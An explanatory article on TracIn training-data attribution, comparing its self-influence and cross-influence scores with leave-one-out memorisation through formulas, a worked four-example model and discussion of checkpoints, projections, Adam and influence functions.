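# TracIn self-influence and cross-influence as measures of memorisation and generalisation in neural networks

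## What do memorisation, self-influence and cross-influence mean?

TracIn is a method for estimating how much one training example changed a neural network's performance on another example. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) as a practical tool for analysing training data, for instance to find mislabelled examples. Self-influence is a training example's estimated effect on the network's prediction for that same example, and cross-influence is its estimated effect on the prediction for a different one. Researchers often read high self-influence as a sign that the network memorised the example, and cross-influence as a sign of generalisation, meaning that what the network learned from one example carries over to others.

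*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines a more direct measure of memorisation, which compares the network trained with the example to the network trained without it. TracIn needs far less computation than that comparison, so it matters whether the two measures agree.

### Training a network

A training set is the collection of examples that a network learns from. In image classification, each example is a picture paired with a label that names a category, such as "cat". The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a picture, it returns a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability is its prediction.

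The loss measures how bad the network's output is on one example, so lower is better. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. Loss can change when accuracy doesn't. If the correct label is "cat" and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the prediction is right both times, but the loss drops from 0.51 to 0.11. This matters because Feldman's measure counts right and wrong predictions, while TracIn works with loss.

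Training lowers the loss through many small adjustments. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise as that parameter increased. A gradient descent step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the parameters before step $t$, $z_t$ is the example used at that step, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\eta_t$ is the step size, also called the learning rate. If a parameter's entry in the gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.1, that parameter decreases by 0.2. The network uses the same parameters for every picture, so a step that lowers the loss on one cat picture also raises or lowers the loss on other pictures, which is how one example influences another.

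In practice, each step uses the average gradient of a minibatch, a small group of examples, and training goes through the whole set many times. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, Pruthi and colleagues used minibatches of 1,000 and made 270 passes, or 13,500 steps. Programmers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, from time to time during training.

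The starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random, so two networks trained on identical data differ somewhat and may classify a particular picture differently. A network that fits its training set can still do badly on test data, meaning pictures it did not train on, and the difference in accuracy is called the generalisation gap. Feldman gives typical accuracies of 95–100% on training data and, in many cases, 50–80% on test data.

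### Leaving one example out

The obvious way to find out what an example did is to train again without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this idea, leave-one-out influence, back to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. For neural networks, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write the influence of training example $i$ on any example $z$, with picture $x$ and label $y$, as

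$$\mathrm{infl}(A, S, i, z) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x) = y] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x) = y]$$

$S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is $S$ without example $i$, $A$ is the training procedure, and $h$ is a network it produces. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, so in practice each one is the share of many trained networks that get $z$ right. A positive value means that example $i$ helped. Influence can also be measured with loss, by subtracting the loss with $i$ from the loss without it, so that a positive value still means $i$ helped. Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with positive influence a proponent and one with negative influence an opponent.

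Feldman's memorisation score is the special case in which $z$ is example $i$ itself:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

In an invented example, 99% of networks trained with an ordinary photograph of a tabby predict "cat", as do 98% of those trained without it. The photograph's score is 0.01, because networks can learn to recognise the tabby from the other cats in the training set. A photograph of a hairless cat in a knitted jumper scores 0.85, because 97% of networks get it right after training on it and only 12% get it right otherwise.

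In a third case, an example has a low score because it is too hard to learn. Suppose most networks misclassify a blurred picture even when it is in the training set: 30% classify it correctly when trained on it, and 25% when not. Its score is 0.05, close to the tabby's. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in web documents, where the very hardest texts had low scores because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them. A high score therefore requires that the network fits the example and that the rest of the data does not predict it.

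Feldman expects the score to be non-negative for most practical training procedures, and suggests calling a label memorised when its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. The cut-off is a convention, and Feldman and Zhang used 0.25 when they looked for memorised images that affect test images.

Feldman proved that, in expectation over possible training sets, the average score over a training set equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on examples left out of training. So a network with 99% training accuracy and 75% accuracy on new pictures should have an average score of about 0.24. A score for each example is also useful, because the same average could come from about a quarter of the examples scoring near 1 or from all of them scoring about 0.24.

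### The influence matrix

Influence has a value for every pair of examples, so we can arrange the values in a grid called the influence matrix, with a row for each training example and a column for each example that the network has to predict. The diagonal entries are self-influence and the rest are cross-influence. Our example matrix includes the tabby and the hairless cat again, along with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", a case used in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). The numbers are again invented. The last column is a test picture, so it has no diagonal entry.

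| Influence of ↓ on → | Tabby | Hairless cat | Cat labelled "chair" | Second hairless cat (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | **0.01** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hairless cat | 0.00 | **0.85** | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.90** | −0.01 |

The cross-influences between training pictures are zero because a network that fits nearly all of its training set classifies the hairless cat correctly whether or not the tabby was in the set. Removing one training example therefore barely changes accuracy on another. Accuracy on test pictures can change more, and Feldman and Zhang looked for cross-influence there. The alternative is to train many networks on random subsets, so that the example to predict is missing from a good share of them.

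In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used the subset method to compute a full influence matrix for 1,500 question-and-answer records. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, each on about half of the records, and measured influence on the loss. Training on a record usually affected the model's prediction for that record more than training on any other record did, so the matrix had a clear diagonal. The off-diagonal values varied a lot, with some reaching 2 and others negative, which means that training on one record made the model worse at another.

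Self-influence, the diagonal, can be read as memorisation. If removing a picture from the training set ruins the prediction for that picture, the network must have learned what it needed from the picture itself rather than from the other examples. If removing it also hurts predictions for other pictures, the network had learned something from it that it used for them too. Triantafillou and colleagues apply this to undoing a model's training on certain examples. If those examples have low self-influence and low cross-influence, the model stays as it was. If only their self-influence is high, the model fails on those examples alone. If both are high, it also gets worse on other examples.

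When the influence scores come from retraining, the diagonal of the matrix is memorisation by Feldman's definition. TracIn scores on the diagonal only estimate something related, so this reading becomes a hypothesis that needs testing. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same split, with self-influence on the diagonal and cross-influence off it, for a matrix that measures how far the gradients of different examples overlap.

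Even if every value in the matrix were exact, it would still be a hypothesis that the cross-influences measure generalisation. A network trained on 5,000 ordinary cat pictures could do very well on new cats even though removing any single training cat changes almost nothing, so that every cross-influence among them is close to zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples usually has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. Small cross-influences are therefore compatible with excellent generalisation. Large ones are also ambiguous, since a strong effect between two almost identical pictures may only mean that the network memorised the first and therefore gets the second right too.

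A training example with high self-influence can also have high cross-influence. *SoK*, a survey of definitions of memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), describes a continuum among examples with high self-influence, from mislabelled or low-quality examples that help with nothing else to rare but sound examples that help with at least one test example. In the grid above, the hairless cat and the "chair" have nearly the same diagonal entry, and only the test column distinguishes them.

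### Three things people call memorisation

Used loosely, "memorising" an example just means fitting it, so that the network gives the right label after training. This usage owes much to experiments with random labels. Feldman cites one from 2017, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every picture in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. A standard network still reached a training error of 9%, though its error on new pictures was 99.9%. A random label follows no pattern, so a network can fit it only by memorising it in a stricter sense too. A network can fit a true label without memorising it in that stricter sense. It fits the tabby as well as it fits the hairless cat, but the tabby's memorisation score is 0.01.

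In the stricter sense, a network memorises an example if it gets the label right because that example was in the training set. The memorisation score measures this, and TracIn self-influence is supposed to track it. Memorisation in this sense differs from overfitting, the point in training at which performance on new data starts to get worse. Usynin and colleagues object to earlier work that defined memorisation by the generalisation gap, partly because the gap doesn't show which examples were memorised and partly because memorising some examples can improve performance on new data. Their objection is consistent with Feldman's result about averages. A large gap implies a lot of memorisation, but it doesn't imply that the network would do better on new data if it memorised less.

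With language models, people usually use "memorisation" differently, to mean that the model reproduces a passage of its training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several versions of this definition, including one that counts a passage as memorised if the model continues it word for word from its opening. A model can reproduce a passage without depending on any single training example. If a piece of boilerplate appears on thousands of web pages, deleting one page barely affects the model's ability to produce it, so each page has a tiny memorisation score, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, stress that a model can also encode a sequence without reliably producing it under any prompt. They add that producing training text doesn't prove memorisation, because some text is easy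 to guess. The model must generate the text with a higher probability than it would give comparable text from outside the training set.

### Retraining and tracing

Measuring leave-one-out influence directly for a whole dataset is infeasible. Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring one example's score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs without that example, so a dataset of 50,000 examples needs millions of runs.

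One family of methods still compares networks trained with and without an example, but uses each training run to evaluate many examples. Feldman and Zhang left out a random 30% of the data in each run, so they needed only a few thousand networks. The other family, which includes TracIn, traces the actual training run. TracIn attributes to each example the changes in loss from the steps that used it, and approximates those changes from gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it a dynamic method because it uses information from throughout training. They contrast it with static methods such as influence functions, which use the finished network's gradients to estimate the effect of retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) also divides the field into retraining and gradient-based approaches.

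Retraining without an example shows what would have happened in its absence, whereas tracing attributes the changes that occurred during training to individual examples. If the training set holds two copies of the hairless cat, removing one changes little because the other is still there, so retraining gives each copy a score near zero. Tracing can assign influence to both copies. Pruthi and colleagues count this as an advantage of TracIn, and it may well be one for explaining a prediction, but it means that TracIn's scores can differ from memorisation as Feldman defines it.

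Hammoudeh and Lowd nonetheless group TracIn self-influence and the memorisation score together. They note that Feldman and Zhang, and separately Pruthi and colleagues, defined memorisation as the influence of an example on itself, and they write estimated self-influence as an approximation of true self-influence. But in their comparison of seven influence methods, TracIn is one of two that they do not list as estimating leave-one-out influence. Theory therefore gives little idea of how closely TracIn self-influence should agree with the memorisation score, so the agreement has to be tested by experiment. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which groups TracIn with other methods that follow the path of training, says that practitioners cannot tell how large the attribution error is in a given run.

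## How does TracIn compute influence from gradients?

Pruthi and colleagues modelled TracIn on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the total change in a function as the sum of the small changes along a path. In TracIn, the function is the loss on one chosen example, and the path is the series of parameter values the network takes during training.

### From loss changes to gradients

Suppose that training uses one example per step. Let $z$ be a training example and $z'$ the example whose prediction needs explaining. $z'$ can come from the test set or the training set, and for self-influence it is $z$ itself. The ideal influence of $z$ on $z'$ is the total fall in the loss on $z'$ over the steps that used $z$:

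$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\right]$$

If training used $z$ twice, and the loss on $z'$ fell by 0.3 the first time and rose by 0.1 the second time, the ideal influence of $z$ on $z'$ is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$.

Pruthi and colleagues prove a lemma about these scores. Added up over all $n$ training examples, they equal the total reduction in the loss on $z'$ from the start of training to the end:

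$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = \ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

Each training step uses exactly one example, so summing the ideal scores over all examples counts each step once. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel, leaving only the first and last. The ideal scores therefore add up to the whole reduction in loss, which leave-one-out influences don't do.

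The ideal definition cannot be used directly because it requires the loss on $z'$ before and after every training step, so $z'$ must be known before training starts. It also fails for minibatches, since it gives no way to divide the change in loss among the examples that share a step.

Gradients solve both problems. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the parameters $w_t$. For a small step, the change in the loss on $z'$ is roughly the dot product of $g_t(z')$ with the change in the parameters. (To take a dot product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add the results.)

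$$\text{change in loss on } z' \approx g_t(z') \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

This first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight line over the length of the step, and its error shrinks with the square of the step size. In gradient descent, the change in the parameters is $-\eta_t \, g_t(z_t)$. Substituting that gives the predicted fall in loss for one step, and adding up the steps that used $z$ gives TracIn:

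$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$$

The dot product is positive when a parameter change that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$, and negative when the change raises the loss on $z'$.

With a minibatch of $b$ examples, the step follows the average of their gradients. The predicted change in loss is then a sum of $b$ terms, one per example, and each example gets its own term:

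$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd compare this approximation with naively giving every example in the minibatch an equal share of the change in loss. Equal shares would give the same score to examples that helped and examples that hurt. The approximation saves computation and also makes it possible to score each example separately.

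The formula still requires the parameters at every step, which for the CIFAR-10 run described earlier would mean 13,500 saved copies of the network. TracInCP, the practical version, uses only $k$ checkpoints, saved at steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, g_{t_i}(z) \cdot g_{t_i}(z')$$

The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and keeps the step size $\eta_i$ constant. It then replaces the parameters at each visit with those at the next checkpoint. It also drops the factor $1/b$, which doesn't affect rankings if all minibatches have the same size.

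TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, so it does not account for the order in which training visited them. Two identical examples always get the same score. In step-by-step TracIn, their scores can differ by up to several orders of magnitude, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, because training may visit one copy when the loss is high and the other when it is low. The two copies' scores would be equal if averaged over many random orders, and TracInCP is closer to that average than step-by-step TracIn is.

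Pruthi and colleagues also interpret TracInCP as the influence that $z$ would have if the network trained on it at each checkpoint. On this interpretation, $z$ need not be in the training set. A picture that the network never trained on, and so can't have memorised, still has a TracInCP self-influence, which is high if the network performs badly on it.

### Self-influence as size, cross-influence as size and direction

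When $z'$ is $z$, each dot product is between a gradient and itself, which gives its squared length:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \lVert g_{t_i}(z) \rVert^2$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. TracIn self-influence is thus a weighted sum of squared gradient norms, so it can't be negative. Its formula doesn't involve a network trained without $z$. It measures how strongly training on $z$ would change the parameters at the checkpoints.

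An example that strongly changes the parameters is not necessarily useful. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each example by how much closer its update brings the parameters to a target point. Expanding that score produces a squared-norm term that matches TracIn self-influence up to scaling. This term is subtracted, so high self-influence lowers an example's score.

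For two different examples, the dot product is the product of the two norms and the cosine of the angle $\theta_i$ between the gradients:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \lVert g_{t_i}(z) \rVert \, \lVert g_{t_i}(z') \rVert \cos \theta_i$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A cross-influence can be large because the directions agree or only because one gradient is very long. In a text classification task, Pruthi and colleagues found that misclassified training examples appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many test examples because their gradients are long. The team filtered these training examples out to see a clearer pattern.

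The formula also makes TracInCP symmetric, so $z$ has as much influence on $z'$ as $z'$ has on $z$. Retraining influence doesn't have to be symmetric. For example, training on a sharp photograph might help a network with a blurred one far more than the reverse, and TracInCP can't represent that difference.

One way to stop large gradients from dominating influence scores is to divide each gradient by its norm, which leaves only the cosine between gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd find that TracInCP ranks influential examples particularly well after this change. LESS, a method for choosing data to fine-tune language models, also uses cosines, and *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this keeps long answers from dominating through their gradient norms. Normalising doesn't work for self-influence, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always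 1 and every example would get the same score. TracIn self-influence as a measure of memorisation therefore depends entirely on the gradient norms that these methods remove.

### A calculation with four examples

A model with two parameters, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, can show what the scores mean. Its prediction for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, so the gradient is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. The parameters start at $(0, 0)$, the step size is 0.5, and each training step uses one example.

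Examples A, B and C are identical, with $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = 1$. Think of them as three prints of the same tabby photograph. Example D is atypical, like the hairless cat, with $x = (0, 1)$ and $y = 1$. The copies depend only on $w_1$ and D depends only on $w_2$. The first pass goes as follows, with each score being the step size times the squared gradient norm:

| Visit | Gradient | $w$ after the step | Loss on the visited example | Actual fall | First-order score |
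|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 → 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0) | 0.125 → 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| C | (−0.25, 0) | (0.875, 0) | 0.031 → 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| D | (0, −1) | (0.875, 0.5) | 0.5 → 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Each visit halves the remaining prediction error. A full pass therefore cuts the copies' error to an eighth and D's error to a half. The scores depend on the squared error, so in each new pass the copies' scores are 1/64 of what they were in the pass before, and D's score is a quarter. Over many passes, A's score adds up to $0.5 \times \tfrac{64}{63} \approx 0.508$ and D's to $0.5 \times \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.667$. The full influence matrix is:

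| Influence of ↓ on → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.508** | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0 |
| B | 0.127 | **0.127** | 0.127 | 0 |
| C | 0.032 | 0.032 | **0.032** | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.667** |

The copies' scores of 0.508, 0.127 and 0.032 add up to 0.667, the same total that D gets alone. This is the main reason to expect TracIn self-influence to be lower for typical examples. When many examples teach the network the same thing, training on some of them leaves less to learn from the others.

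But the sharing is uneven, and A scores four times as much as B only because it comes first in the training order. If the order changed at random on every pass, each copy would average 0.222. The large step size exaggerates the effect. With a step size of 0.1 and a fixed order, the copies would score 0.213, 0.173 and 0.140.

Each copy influences the other copies exactly as much as it influences itself. A's self-influence of 0.508 isn't far below D's, and only the cross-influences show that the network didn't learn something peculiar to A. A's cross-influences are as high as its self-influence, while D's are all zero.

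Each column adds up to 0.667, although the loss on each example falls by only 0.5, from 0.5 to almost zero. By the lemma, the ideal scores would add up to 0.5. The first-order scores overshoot because they use a straight-line approximation, while the actual loss curve flattens during a step. With a step size of 0.1, the overshoot would be about 5% instead of 33%.

Leave-one-out retraining gives different answers. Without A, the other two copies still bring $w_1$ to 1, so the loss on A still ends at zero and A's influence on itself is zero. The same is true of B and C. Without D, $w_2$ never moves, so the loss on D stays at 0.5.

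| Self-influence by method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal TracIn | 0.381 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| First-order TracIn | 0.508 | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint after the first pass | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four methods rank D first, but their results differ for the copies, as tracing and retraining results generally do for duplicates. Retraining gives the correct result for memorisation in Feldman's sense.

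TracInCP happens to be closer to retraining here than full TracIn is, with D scoring 16 times as much as each copy. This is because the checkpoint comes at the end of the first pass, when the network has nearly finished learning the copies but is only halfway to learning D. A checkpoint at the start would give all four examples a score of 0.5, and one after the second pass would give D 256 times the score of a copy. Each added pass multiplies the ratio by 16, so the ratio depends more on when the checkpoint is taken than on how much more the network memorised D.

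### Checks on MNIST and the choice of checkpoints

Pruthi and colleagues tested their approximations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network of 240,000 parameters. The network was small enough for them to compute influence at every training step. For 100 random test digits, they compared the change in loss predicted from the gradients at each step with the actual change. The correlation was 0.978.

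This is good evidence that the first-order approximation tracks the direction and relative size of the changes in loss. It is weaker evidence about their absolute size, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. In the four-example model, the predicted fall is always four thirds of the actual one, so the correlation would be 1 despite the overshoot. The MNIST check also compares totals for whole minibatches, so it can't show that TracIn divides each total correctly among the examples in the minibatch.

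The next check compared TracInCP with step-by-step TracIn, again for 100 test digits. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to those from step-by-step TracIn than scores from the last checkpoint were. Using more checkpoints improved the match, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling fast. Checkpoints chosen that way were more informative than the same number spaced evenly.

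Gradients become tiny once the network fits its training data, so a late checkpoint adds little to the sum. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more of them where it falls faster. They advise against checkpoints from the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and warn that using only the final network can give noisy results.

Self-influence also ranks examples differently at different checkpoints. In a CIFAR-10 test with deliberately wrong labels, the mislabelled pictures with the highest self-influence included more deer and frogs at checkpoint 30, and more trucks at checkpoint 150. The team attributes this to the network learning to identify different classes at different times. A self-influence score from one checkpoint therefore partly reflects what the network was learning at that point, and adding scores from several checkpoints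 reduces this problem.

The step sizes $\eta_i$ seem to matter less. In the CIFAR-10 run, the step size fell in stages to a thousandth of its peak, so the formula gives late checkpoints very little weight. Yet weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results for finding wrong labels. This may be because the late gradients are so small that their weight hardly matters.

The advice on checkpoints is meant to help reproduce full TracIn, not to measure memorisation. In the four-example model, full TracIn gives copy A a self-influence of 0.508, whereas retraining gives zero. A set of checkpoints could therefore match full TracIn very well and still be a poor choice for separating A from D.

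### Making the gradients smaller

Self-influence takes fairly little compute because it needs only one gradient per training example at each checkpoint, with no comparisons between examples. For CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues used every 30th of 270 checkpoints, so they needed 450,000 gradients across nine checkpoints, compared with 13.5 million during training. Cross-influence takes more compute because a full matrix for 50,000 training examples has 2.5 billion entries, and each entry is a sum of dot products between gradients that have one component per network parameter.

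Random projection shortens the lists. Take a matrix $G$ with $d$ rows and one column per parameter, where $d$ is much smaller than the number of parameters, and fill it with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Multiplying a gradient $u$ by $G$ gives a sketch, $Gu$, with only $d$ entries. The dot product of two sketches equals the original dot product on average:

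$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Gu) \cdot (Gv)\right] = u \cdot v$$

Someone can therefore save the sketches for the training set once and reuse them for every new test example. The sketches introduce random error, which falls as $d$ grows. For self-influence at a single checkpoint, the error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$ times the true value, or about 14% when $d$ is 100. The relative error can be much larger for cross-influence. If two gradients are nearly at right angles, their true dot product is close to zero, but with $d = 100$ the error is still around a tenth of the product of their norms. The error can therefore exceed a small cross-influence even when self-influence estimates are still usable.

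Another saving applies to fully connected layers, in which every input connects to every output. Such a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to give an output $a = Wx$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the product of a column and a row, $\nabla_a \ell \, x^\top$. A matrix of this kind has rank 1, which means that two short lists determine all of its entries. The dot product of two such gradients splits into two short dot products:

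$$\left(\nabla_a \ell \, x^\top\right) \cdot \left(\nabla_{a'} \ell' \, x'^\top\right) = \left(\nabla_a \ell \cdot \nabla_{a'} \ell'\right)\left(x \cdot x'\right)$$

A layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has two million weights, but this formula needs only 3,001 multiplications. On ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to the fully connected layer of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, at three checkpoints. They combined the formula with random projection to reduce each gradient to 1,472 numbers.

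For the usual classification loss, $\nabla_a \ell$ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the given label. Last-layer self-influence at one checkpoint is the squared length of that list times the squared length of the layer's input $x$. With two possible labels, the first factor is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ for a picture whose label has probability 0.9, and $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$ for one whose label has probability 0.1. For inputs of similar length, last-layer self-influence therefore mostly measures how badly the network predicts the label at the checkpoints.

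Using only the last layer's gradients can miss some effects of training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd point to attacks that plant harmful examples in the training data and are visible only in a network's first layer. They also note that TracIn's inventors later acknowledged that using only the last layer gives worse results. Pruthi and colleagues used only that layer for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so those results may not hold for gradients of the whole network.

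### What changes under Adam

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, of recent gradients, and $v$, of their squares. Leaving out some corrections, its update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

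The division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ changes the meaning of self-influence. Instead of the squared norm, the sum over parameters becomes

$$\eta_t \sum_j \frac{g_j^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,j}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $g_j$ is the entry for parameter $j$ in the example's gradient. A gradient entry now counts for more if that parameter usually has small gradients. An atypical example that depends on parameters which other examples rarely move would gain weight relative to the plain TracIn score. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, note that LESS and another method, TrackStar, already correct influence scores for this rescaling, whereas TracIn implicitly assumes plain gradient descent.

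Momentum, which uses $m$ instead of the current gradient, is harder to handle because an example's gradient keeps moving the parameters for many steps after training visits it, and each step mixes the effects of many earlier examples. Weight decay also changes the loss, but no example is responsible for that change.

AdamW adds a further complication, as *INFUSER* (2026) explains, because each example's gradient also enters $v$, the denominator that rescales the other examples' gradients. The update is then no longer a sum of separate contributions that can be cleanly assigned to the examples in a minibatch. The usual workaround is to treat $v$ as fixed while scoring. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) does this in an exact decomposition of the loss, with separate terms for momentum and weight decay.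 Such a decomposition accounts for the step that happened, but it doesn't show what the step would have been without a given example, because removing the example would also have changed $v$.

Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation should change for other optimisers, but expect the practical TracInCP formula to stay the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd, however, think that matching Adam would require substantial changes and make TracIn much less simple.

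*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* provides the best evidence on the size of the problem. Its experiments train networks with AdamW, remove one example from one training step, continue training as before, and record how the final loss changes. They then compare these changes with two sets of predictions, one derived for plain gradient descent and one for AdamW. For GPT-2, a small language model, at the lowest learning rate, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.48 for the plain gradient descent predictions and 0.84 for the AdamW predictions. For a small image network on MNIST at an intermediate learning rate, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.51.

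Even with the AdamW version, which matches the optimiser, the same image network reached a correlation of only 0.09 at the highest learning rate. The remaining error came mostly from the first-order approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. When few steps remained, the predictions ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly. So the good single-step result on MNIST doesn't guarantee accuracy over a whole training run.

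The experiments behind these figures used SGD-influence as the plain version, not TracIn. Unlike TracIn, SGD-influence also tracks how later training steps change an example's effect. In the four-example model, suppose that training skipped its first visit to A. Each later visit to a copy would halve the resulting error until none remained by the end. SGD-influence includes this decay, but TracIn doesn't, so A keeps its full credit of 0.5 for that visit. Both methods share the mismatch with AdamW.

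Matching a score more closely to the optimiser doesn't always make it more useful. Fan and colleagues used gradient scores to choose data while training language models with several optimisers. When they trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, they selected better data using scores based on AdamW's rescaling than using scores based on Muon's own. They judged the data by how well the trained model performed, which is different from testing how accurately the scores measured each example's effect.

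### Influence functions

Influence functions, the main gradient-based alternative, use only the finished network. Up to a constant factor, the influence of $z$ on $z'$ is $\nabla \ell(\hat{w}, z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat{w}, z)$, where $\hat{w}$ is the final set of parameters and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse estimates how far the best parameters would shift if $z$ had slightly less weight. TracIn omits this correction, and *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes the omission as a trade-off that avoids a prohibitive computation. For the MNIST network with 240,000 parameters, the full Hessian would have 57.6 billion entries. Pruthi and colleagues had to estimate the inverse with a random procedure that sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores. The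 classical derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely do. Even at an exact minimum, the method can miss memorisation. In the four-example model, training ends at $w = (1, 1)$, where every gradient is zero, so influence functions give every example a score of zero. That score is right for the three copies but wrong for D, whose loss would be 0.5 if the model were retrained without it. TracIn avoids this failure because it uses gradients from before the network had learned D.

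### Implementation and reputation in 2025 and 2026

Captum, a library for interpreting PyTorch models, offers three versions of TracInCP, which are described in its *Tutorial for TracInCP method*. The first uses gradients from any layers the user specifies, and the second uses only the last fully connected layer. The third also stores sketches of the training examples so that users can look up proponents and opponents almost instantly, but the tutorial advises against using it for self-influence. The tutorial recommends at least five checkpoints, preferably from times when the loss fell a lot, and lets users replace the learning rate with 1 if they don't have it.

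In the tutorial, the last-layer version took half a minute to compute self-influence for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, using six checkpoints of a small network. The tutorial also describes an influence score, "roughly speaking", as how much higher the loss would be after removing the example and retraining. That describes leave-one-out influence, and it would be wrong for copy A. A user who took the description literally would interpret every high self-influence score as memorisation.

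Researchers now often use TracIn as a baseline for newer methods. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies it to image generators and GPT-2, using evenly spaced checkpoints and random projections. For GPT-2, the projections reduce each gradient to 196,608 numbers. TracIn was the only method in that comparison without a regularisation setting to tune. *Traceprop* (2026) presents a tool that records compressed gradients during training, and describes TracIn as the closest earlier method in spirit. It criticises TracIn for having to store or replay gradients and for not preconditioning them, which would mean rescaling them by curvature or by the optimiser.

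Other work deliberately keeps the simple dot product. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares gradients to trace losses of safety in language models back to training documents. It builds on a method with a curvature correction but drops the correction because it uses the scores only to rank documents. This is reasonable if only the order matters and the correction wouldn't change it much, but not if a score is meant to be read as an amount, such as the share of an example's loss reduction that came from memorising it.

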